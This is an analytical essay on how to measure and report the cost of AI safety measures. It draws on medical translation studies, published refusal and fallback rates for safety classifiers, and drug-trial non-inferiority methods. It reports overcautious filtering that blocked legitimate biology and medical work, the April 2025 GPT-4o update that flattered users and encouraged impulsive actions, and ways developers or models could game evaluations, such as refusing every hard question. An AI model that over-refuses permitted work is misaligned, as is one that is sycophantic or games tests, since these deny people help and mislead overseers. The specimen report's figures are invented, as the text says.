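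Tools with similar average scores can make different numbers of harmful errors. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had three tools translate four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. Judging by the results for each language, Copilot and Google Translate each produced three potentially harmful translations out of 12, two in Albanian and one in Portuguese, while ChatGPT-4 produced none. With only 12 translations per tool and one reviewer per language, chance could explain this difference.

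*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison by language. The study divided 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections. It tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a specialised translation system that the hospital preferred to a language model because it feared invented text. Translators who didn't know which version was which graded the errors from 1 ("harms patient") to 5 ("no effect on patient care"). Martos and colleagues counted grades 1 to 3, which include errors that only delay care, as clinically impactful.

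| Language | Sections with an impactful error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with an impactful error: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

A fair comparison includes the professionals' errors, because a hospital that rejects machine translation still doesn't get perfect instructions. It may not get any in time, since professional translations often take several days. But the machine-translated Somali instructions were far worse than the professional ones. In Chinese, the AI translations averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy (accuracy and completeness), although more than half of the sections had a clinically impactful error.

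Unusually for this field, Martos and colleagues set a margin for how much lower the AI translations could score than the professional ones and still pass, 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The AI's Spanish translations passed on error severity, with a mean of 4.66 against 4.69 for the professionals. But a margin of 0.2 would allow 1 section in 20 to fall from a grade of 5 to a grade of 1. Eight of the 34 Spanish instructions from the AI had a clinically impactful error, compared with four from the professionals. That difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the AI was more dangerous in Spanish, but it also can't rule out that the AI doubled the rate of these errors.

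The evidence about harm is weakest for the newest models in these studies. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 public documents about vaccines and cancer, in eight languages. The models translated each document and then put it back into English. A program called LaBSE scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The models' averages ranged from 0.921 to 0.987, and Haitian Creole scored as well as Spanish.

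No person checked the translations for errors. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that quality scores may miss an invented dose or a "take" that becomes "do not take", yet they conclude that the models "reliably preserve medical meaning". They also call the results for common and less common languages equivalent, despite warning in another passage that they had not shown equivalence. The scores are good evidence that translation into Haitian Creole no longer fails badly, but they don't provide a new rate of clinically significant errors to replace the 33.3% from 2024.

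*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* used human reviewers in a pilot with Claude Sonnet at one hospital. The reviewers flagged one case, which involved regional differences in Spanish vocabulary. Earlier tools already did best in Spanish, so this result is weak evidence about translations for speakers of Somali or Armenian.

All these harm rates are reviewers' estimates of what an error could do, and none of the studies followed patients after they went home. Some errors would do no harm because an interpreter or pharmacist corrected them. Other errors would cause harm that the hospital never recorded, because a patient who can't read the English original may not know that the translation was wrong.

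### Can doctors catch the dangerous translations?

A doctor who doesn't read Chinese needs another way to decide whether a Chinese translation is safe to give a patient. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of help in a randomised experiment with 65 physicians. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient.

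All 65 physicians first made these decisions without help. Then 30 saw a quality estimation label from a version of COMET, indicating whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The other 35 saw a back-translation, which was Google's translation of the Chinese into English.

The main measure combined accuracy with confidence. A correct decision earned the physician's confidence rating divided by 5, and a wrong decision lost the same amount. By this measure's average, quality estimation was clearly the better aid. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average score in the quality estimation group rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6 with it, while the average in the back-translation group rose only from 7.9 to 8.6.

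The result reversed for the dangerous translations. One sentence told the patient how often to take two antibiotics, and bilingual physicians had judged its translation highly risky. In the back-translation group, 94% of physicians correctly withheld it, compared with 53% in the quality estimation group. For a mistranslated sentence about draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. The gap was smaller, at 97% and 80%, for the only translation rated life-threatening, which concerned epilepsy drugs.

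The labels explain much of this. Nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate clinical risk, but COMET gave only two of those nine its worst label. Both of the highly risky translations got the middle label, so physicians were told that most of the meaning had survived. That may have been true of the antibiotic sentence as a whole, but it was a poor guide to whether to use the translation.

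Back-translation can introduce errors that weren't in the Chinese translation, or correct ones that were. Physicians who saw it did worse than the other group on adequate translations, so some of their success at catching severe errors may have come from distrusting translations in general. The experiment used 28 sentences, chosen partly because they were hard to translate, so its results can't be used to estimate how often either aid would fail in a hospital. But they show that the aid with the better average score can be worse at stopping severe errors, a problem that also affects critical error detectors.

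### The published cost of safety filters

Safety filters can also interfere with medical translation. A content filter blocked two of the 176 translations that Anyaegbuna and colleagues requested from Kimi K2, probably because of anatomical or disease terms. The team warned that documents about reproductive cancers or sexually transmitted infections could also be blocked.

Anthropic has published several measurements of safety filters on its customers' traffic. Its constitutional classifiers are separate AI models, trained from written rules, that look for dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000, and increased the computing needed by 23.7%. The filters leave the main model unchanged, so training them does not reduce its capabilities.

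The next version screens all traffic with a check on the model's internal activity that needs little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in which the new system assessed real traffic without affecting the answers. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

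In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards. When classifiers detect a request about certain subjects, a weaker model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. It also said that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the weaker model, at the time Claude Opus 4.8.

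Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly by letting through everyday health questions, schoolwork and more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

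| Safeguard | Published figure | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 0.38 points more refusals | conversations |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 0.05% refused | queries |
| Fable 5 at launch | under 5% with a fallback | sessions |
| Fable 5 after the August update | about 85% fewer | biology fallbacks |

These figures are hard to compare because each counts something different. If a conversation has ten queries and each has an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.5% of conversations will include a refusal. That is higher than the 0.38 points for the earlier system, even though 0.05% looks almost eight times lower. The rates also combine refusals of harmless requests with correct refusals of dangerous ones. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring real traffic, but a company that chooses what to count can pick the unit that makes its results look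 best.

### Who bears the blocked requests

A filter that affects a small share of all traffic can affect a large share of one profession's work. Suppose a service has a million sessions a week, 10,000 of them from toxicology researchers (all numbers in this example are invented). At launch, a biology filter sends 40,000 sessions to a weaker model, which is 4% of the total but includes 80% of the toxicologists' sessions. An update then removes 85% of these fallbacks, and everyday users benefit first.

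| Users (invented figures) | Sessions | Fallbacks at launch | Fallbacks after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology researchers | 10,000 | 8,000 (80%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 32,000 (3.2%) | 0 (0%) |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 40,000 (4%) | 6,000 (0.6%) |

The company could truthfully announce that fallbacks now affect only 0.6% of sessions, even though most of the toxicologists' sessions still go to the weaker model.

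The harm from a fallback depends on how much worse the weaker model is. Suppose the weaker model makes a dangerous mistake in 3 of every 1,000 sessions and the stronger model in 1. At launch, fallbacks would add 80 dangerous mistakes per million sessions, an increase of 0.008 percentage points across the service. The toxicologists would see 16 of these added mistakes in 10,000 sessions, an increase of 0.16 points, which is twenty times the increase across the service. Neither of Anthropic's announcements compares the two models' rates of serious mistakes on the requests passed to the weaker model.

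Anthropic discloses which users its deployed safeguards affect. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, advises against using Fable for professional biology research and drug development, and tells people who work on offensive cybersecurity techniques to expect high fallback rates. The safeguards also affect a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models. The company hasn't given the rate for each group in these announcements.

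The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model then answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The weaker model has filters too. According to a separate Anthropic help page, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may pass some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also charges customers for some requests that a classifier blocks before any answer appears, including those about biology. It says it does this because charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters and because false alarms are rarest in these categories.

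There is a good argument for accepting this uneven burden. A filter aimed at biological weapons has to affect biologists more than accountants, and an answer from a slightly weaker model is much better than a refusal. Anthropic has also set up programmes that give verified researchers broader access. But arguing that the benefit justifies the burden is different from claiming that the burden is negligible.

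Over-refusal benchmarks show little about how a model serves people in a particular job, because their categories rarely correspond to jobs. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with a harmless second meaning, as in a question about how to kill a Python process, and another asks about historical events. When Ma and colleagues' training roughly doubled a model's over-refusal rate on XSTest, the model refused 26 more prompts. Those refusals could have been spread evenly over the ten types or could have included every prompt of one type. Even results by type would show little about how often the model refuses a toxicologist's safe work questions.

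The safeguards can also make ordinary capability benchmarks harder to run. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. If evaluators drop those prompts, they measure Fable 5 only where the safeguards have no effect. Including the prompts better reflects what customers receive, but the score then combines the results of two models and depends on how many questions concern biology or hacking.

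### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Live tests can also give a favourable average for a model that behaves badly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

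OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good before the release. In an A/B test, which gives some users the old version and others the new one, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that specifically measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

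The episode shows a failure of release testing. It doesn't measure an alignment tax, because the update wasn't a safety measure that OpenAI was comparing with an unprotected model, and nobody published a count of severe failures before and after. It also shows why user approval is a poor test for this kind of harm, because someone who enjoys being flattered may rate a flattering answer highly.

The A/B test still had an advantage over the other observations in this section, such as fallback rates and customer complaints, because assigning users to versions at random lets a company separate the effect of an update from differences between users. A random trial of a safety filter could measure its effect on severe mistakes if the company reviewed a sample of answers from both groups by severity, including answers nobody had complained about.

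## How to report a claim of negligible cost

Drug companies often have to support a similar claim. When an effective treatment already exists for a dangerous illness, a company can't ethically give some patients a placebo, so it tries to show that its new drug isn't much worse than the existing one. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) call this a non-inferiority comparison. AI developers can borrow much from the rules for these trials and for reporting serious harms.

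### How drug trials set a margin

In a non-inferiority trial, as in a one-sided equivalence test, the company sets a margin before the trial, and the drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the loss of effectiveness lies below it. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the example of reteplase, which dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. A new drug had to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. A trial ruled out a rise that large, and FDA approved reteplase.

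This margin had a medical basis, because it combined the known benefit of the old drug with a judgement about how much of that benefit it was acceptable to lose. Margins for AI models rarely have a comparable basis. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* acknowledges that its 5-point margin was based on the researcher's own judgement rather than an external standard.

EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for public comment, strongly discourages companies from choosing or changing a margin after the trial, because they can hardly prove that the results didn't influence their choice. Small details should also be set in advance. The plan for *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* required at least seven of eight training runs to stay within 5 points on each task. One run lost exactly 5 points on the tool task, and the plan didn't specify whether that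 counted as within 5 points. The author counted it, which made seven. The task failed on another criterion, but in a closer case that choice would have decided the result. Only the author's records date the plan, so an outside reader can't confirm when it was written.

A drug can pass a non-inferiority trial and still be measurably worse than the drug it was compared with, so the FDA warns that passing rarely justifies calling the two "equivalent" or "similar". Likewise, a developer whose model passes a test that allows a loss of up to 2 points should report a loss of less than 2 points, not that the model's abilities are "preserved".

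Careless work also makes a trial easier to pass. If patients skip their pills or doctors measure the results badly, two drugs look more alike than they are. Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. The EMA considers a trial with a third group on placebo the best design scientifically, because a trial that can't detect a difference between the old drug and a placebo can't show much about the new one. Giving patients a placebo is often unethical, but a similar check is easy with AI. An evaluator can include a deliberately damaged version of the model, or mix in answers with known severe errors, and check that the test detects them.

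### Why trials report serious harms separately

FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) defines a serious adverse event as one that causes death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. The definition depends on what happens to the patient, not on how intense a symptom is, so a severe headache usually doesn't qualify. Trial reports conventionally list and briefly describe each serious event, for patients on the old treatment as well as the new one, even when the average result is good.

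Diabetes drugs show why a separate test can be necessary. The FDA approves them mainly for lowering HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. A drug could lower HbA1c and still cause heart attacks, so in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) the FDA asked companies for separate evidence about heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Before approval, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk of these events had to be below 1.8 times the control group's risk. If the limit was above 1.3 times, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3.

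The same guidance closed several loopholes. Under it, an independent committee judged each possible heart attack or stroke without knowing which treatment the patient had taken. Companies had to include older and sicker patients, who were likely to take the drug once it was on sale. FDA also said that a best estimate of 1.5 times the risk wouldn't be reassuring even if the confidence interval stayed below 1.8.

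### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

FDA limits its 2016 guidance to whether a drug works and explicitly excludes using it to evaluate safety. EMA's draft is closer to what AI developers need. It includes "non-inferior safety" as a separate aim and bases the margin for safety concerns on a clinical judgement, such as how much added risk is acceptable.

A drug has a defined use and group of patients, while people use a chatbot for thousands of tasks that no developer could test one by one. Drug trials also count actual deaths and hospital stays, while evaluators of AI answers usually have to predict what would happen if somebody relied on the answers. A trial of two years or more, which the FDA suggested for diabetes drugs, would outlast most AI models.

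AI models are easier to test than drugs in one respect, because researchers can give two versions of a model the same request but can't repeat a patient's heart attack with the other drug.

### A reporting procedure

These precedents and the evidence from translation and language models suggest seven steps:

1. **Name the safety measure and the baseline.** If the baseline already had safety training, the result covers only the additional cost. The report should also give the system prompt and test format, because a test can bypass the measure, as Ma and colleagues' capability benchmarks did.
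2. **Fix a margin for each task, and a separate one for severe failures, before testing.** Every task has to pass on its own, so a gain in one can't pay for a loss in another. A margin suited to ordinary mistakes would allow far too many dangerous ones. Giving the plan to an outside party lets readers check its date.
3. **Report how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.** The difference between the two scores doesn't show how much changed.
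4. **Give the number of errors at each level of severity beside any weighted score.** Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own.
5. **Give an upper limit on the rate of severe failures, even if there were none.** Otherwise a clean result from 100 answers looks as good as one from 30,000. The limit should allow for errors that the reviewers missed.
6. **Show the worst group of users and the worst individual answers.** A small group can bear most of the harm, and readers can judge for themselves whether an answer is dangerous.
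7. **List the uses that the test doesn't cover.** Readers will otherwise assume that the result applies to their own.

### A specimen report

Suppose a developer gives a hospital AI assistant extra safety training and announces, "Safety training preserves the assistant's abilities. Its average score changed by less than one point." The report below could replace that claim. Its numbers and examples are invented, and its limits are one-sided 95% confidence limits.

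| Test plan | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Safety measure | Training to refuse requests for help with harming people |
| Baseline | The same model just before this training; it had already had standard safety training |
| Requests | 30,000 unrelated requests from hospital staff, 10,000 for each task; each version answered once, using the hospital's system prompt |
| Margins | A loss of 1 point for translation and drug questions and 2 points for summaries; a rise of 3 severe failures per 10,000 requests |
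| Severe failure | An answer or refusal that could lead to hospital treatment, lasting harm or death if staff relied on it |
| Review | Three qualified reviewers graded each answer without knowing which version wrote it, and the majority decided |
| Check on reviewers | They caught 180 of 200 known severe errors, taken from earlier real use and mixed in with the answers |
| Date of plan | An outside auditor received it before testing began |

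| Task | Acceptable before | Acceptable after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in points | Loss could be as high as | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 92.0% | 91.8% | 310 | 290 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | Below margin |
| Drug questions | 88.0% | 87.7% | 400 | 370 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | Below margin |
| Summaries | 90.0% | 88.4% | 480 | 320 | −1.6 | 2.1 | 2 | Not shown |

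| Worst likely consequence | Errors before | Errors after | Upper limit on rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on care | 2,420 | 2,614 | – |
| Delay or extra appointment | 540 | 560 | – |
| Severe failure | 40 | 36 | 18 per 10,000 |
| Potentially fatal (included in severe) | 3 | 0 | 1.1 per 10,000 |

| Further results | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Change in severe failures | 22 new and 26 removed; the rate could have risen by up to 2.7 per 10,000, below the margin |
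| Disputed grades | Severe according to at least one reviewer: 66 before, 61 after; according to all three: 21 before, 17 after |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | 300 before, 390 after, included in the errors above |
| Worst group | Somali translations: 4 severe failures before and 9 after in 500 requests; the rate after could be as high as 3.5% |
| Smallest group | Armenian translations: no severe failures in 150 requests; the rate could still be as high as 2.2% |
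| Worst answers after training | A translation gave 2 days of antibiotics instead of 12; a summary left out kidney disease; the model refused to give a nurse a safe infusion rate. An appendix prints all 36 |
| Not covered | Longer conversations, other languages, use by patients without staff, deliberate attacks, later versions of the model |

The original announcement was true. The average fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.96 points, so the claim would pass a formal test with a margin of 1 point. But it would pass only because the average includes translation and drug questions, which dilute the loss on summaries.

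Summaries miss their margin by less than a tenth of a point. A developer who hadn't set the margin in advance could have picked 2.5 points and reported three passes.

The limits on severe failures assume that reviewers miss a tenth of them, as they did with the known errors. Without that correction, the limit on the rate would be 16 per 10,000 instead of 18. The correction works only if new errors are about as easy to spot as the known ones.

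The rise in Somali could easily be due to chance. The group with the worst result among many also tends to look worse than it is, because its result is probably partly bad luck. The rise is still a good reason to test more Somali translations before patients receive them.

### Three grades of claim

Developers would mislead fewer readers if they stated which of these claims their evidence supports:

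| Claim | Evidence needed | In the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| "No loss detected" | A comparison that found no significant fall | True of translation and drug questions, but not of summaries |
| "Loss below the margin on these tasks" | A limit on the loss that is smaller than a margin set in advance, for each named task | True of translation (1 point) and drug questions (1 point) |
| "Severe failures below a stated rate" | An upper limit from independent answers, with a check on how many failures reviewers miss | True at 18 per 10,000 across all requests |

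"No loss detected" is the weakest claim, because a developer can make it after running only a small test. Most of the earlier claims about preserved abilities are no stronger. "Loss below the margin" rules out ordinary damage but not rare, severe failures.

A limit on the rate of severe failures addresses them directly, but a model could meet it while its ordinary answers became much worse. Showing whether the safety measure caused any of the failures also requires a comparison with the baseline. A developer who wants to claim negligible cost for a medical assistant therefore needs a margin on every task, a limit on the rate of severe failures and a limit on how much that rate increases over the baseline.

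The specimen supports a longer statement than the original announcement: "On single requests from hospital staff, training lowered scores by less than 1 point on translation and drug questions. Summary scores fell by 1.6 points, and we can't rule out a drop of more than our 2-point limit. Fewer than 18 in 10,000 answers had severe failures, and training raised that rate by fewer than 3 in 10,000, if at all."

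### Matching the claim to the evidence

A claim also has to match the setting in which it was tested. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should tie every claim about alignment to the level at which they gathered the evidence. They distinguish four levels: the model and its training, its responses to fixed inputs, its behaviour over a conversation, and its use within an organisation that has its own rules and oversight.

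They give the example of two clinical systems built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies first. The systems can give very different advice, but a test of the model alone can't tell them apart. In their notation, deployed behaviour is

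B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as the system prompt and tools, and C is the context, including the users and their supervision. Testing M reveals B only if S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

To support the argument, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it, which matters when a doctor has to catch a wrong dose. They also ran three models with four different system prompts and had two outside coders grade the 180 transcripts. When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.7 to state its assumptions and uncertainty and offer ways to check its answer, its score for helping users verify answers rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every prompt. Each of these averages comes from only 12 transcripts, and the study didn't count severe failures. But the study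 is good evidence that a result from one system prompt may not hold with another, and that a prompt's effect depends on the model.

Their rule for stronger claims needs a correction. They write that evidence from one level is enough for a claim at that level and gives "only an upper bound" for higher ones. But Claude did much better with the additional instructions than without them, so its score without them was not an upper bound on what a deployed system could do. A pharmacist who checks every answer could also make a system safer than its model. Because evidence from a lower level sets no limit in either direction, there is a stronger reason to test the system people will use.

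The specimen tests single responses with the hospital's own system prompt. It provides little evidence about long conversations and none about whether busy nurses notice mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a six-row form in which developers can answer "not measured". They admit that a developer could write this in every row, but then a reader would see at once that a claim about real use had no evidence.

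### Cost, judgement and gaming

Large samples are expensive to grade. At about a dollar each, the rate for translated segments, grading 60,000 answers for the specimen would cost around $60,000, and longer answers would cost more. Automatic screening removes most of the work but makes rare failures harder to rule out. Suppose a detector flags 1,500 of 30,000 answers, and reviewers read those plus 3,000 of the others. Even if none of the 3,000 is a severe failure, the rate among the unflagged answers could still be 1 in 1,000, so reviewers can no longer show that severe failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

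If a filter acts on answers that the model has already written and changes only 300 out of 30,000, reviewers can find every new failure by comparing those 300 answers with the originals. This shortcut doesn't work for safety training, which changes the wording of most answers, and it doesn't give the total rate of severe failures.

A developer with a small budget can also make a weaker claim. Three thousand answers with no severe failures support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of such failures, which may be enough for a supervised trial. The developer could then follow the FDA's model for diabetes drugs, which sets a looser limit before release and a stricter one once more evidence is available.

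Severity is subjective, but giving every mistake the same weight in an average is also a judgement about severity, and a poor one. Defining severe failures by their consequences and hiding which version wrote each answer both reduce disagreement between reviewers. Reporting the disputed grades shows whether the remaining disagreement matters. In the specimen, severe failures fall slightly whether the rule requires one, two or all three reviewers to call a failure severe, so the choice of rule doesn't change the conclusion.

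Developers could also game the measurement of rare severe failures. They might choose a severity level that their model happens to pass, divide users into groups that spread the failures evenly, or train the model on the test. A model that refuses every difficult question would also make few dangerous mistakes. Fixing the severity levels and groups in advance prevents the simplest tricks, and counting harmful refusals as failures removes the reward for refusing. Training on the test is harder to prevent. The best protection is an outside evaluator who tests the model on new, unpublished requests, because readers can't detect this kind of training even from a well-designed report.

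### The risk of blocking useful safety measures

A strict standard can reject a good safety measure by chance. Lommel and colleagues recommend statistical quality control for very small samples and note that it expresses its results as two risks, the producer's risk that a good batch fails and the consumer's risk that a bad one passes. Suppose a safety measure adds one severe failure per 100,000 answers, a tenth of what the margin allows. If the rule is no new failures in 30,000 answers, the measure will still fail about 26% of the time. Allowing one failure in 47,000 answers reduces this to 8%, and allowing two in 63,000 reduces it to under 3%. In all three cases, a measure that adds one failure per 10,000 answers has about a 5% chance of passing, so a larger test protects developers without exposing users to more risk.

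Regulators can decide that a standard was too broad, as FDA did with its diabetes rule. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the 2008 guidance, reported that none of the completed heart trials had found a higher risk of events caused by blocked blood supply, and that some had found a lower risk of cardiovascular events. FDA's advisers wanted further trials to depend on warning signs from each drug rather than on one rule for all drugs. That is a fair argument against demanding the largest test for every AI safety measure, regardless of its purpose.

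FDA didn't go back to relying on blood sugar alone, however. In the new draft, it asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to each drug in late-stage trials, and for minimum numbers of vulnerable patients, including 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65. It also keeps the independent assessment of heart problems. These are modest samples for rare harms, since if none of 600 patients has a given side effect, that rules out only rates above about 1 in 200. Doctors also learned from the trials under the old rule that some of the drugs protect the heart.

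The best answer to the objection is to apply the same test to the model without the safety measure. Suppose that in 30,000 requests, the model without the measure makes 40 severe mistakes and gives dangerous help 60 times. With the measure, it makes 50 severe mistakes and gives dangerous help 5 times. The specimen's margin allows an increase of only 9 severe mistakes, so a developer who counted only severe mistakes would reject the measure. But the total number of severe failures, counting both kinds, falls from 100 to 55, so rejecting the measure would leave people with the more dangerous model.

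The FDA similarly accepts that an important advantage, such as better safety, may justify a larger margin for a new drug. An AI developer could do the same if it sets the larger margin in advance and measures the benefit as carefully as the harm. Otherwise, it could use a speculative estimate of disasters prevented to excuse almost any number of wrong doses. The report should also count the additional mistakes and the prevented disasters separately, because the patients harmed by the mistakes may not be the people protected from misuse.

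A safety measure that misses a margin may still be worth adopting. EMA treats even a pass as one part of a decision that weighs all of a drug's benefits and risks. The hospital in the specimen could reasonably adopt the safety training despite the loss on summaries, have staff check each summary against the patient's notes, and keep using professional translators for Somali until it has more data.
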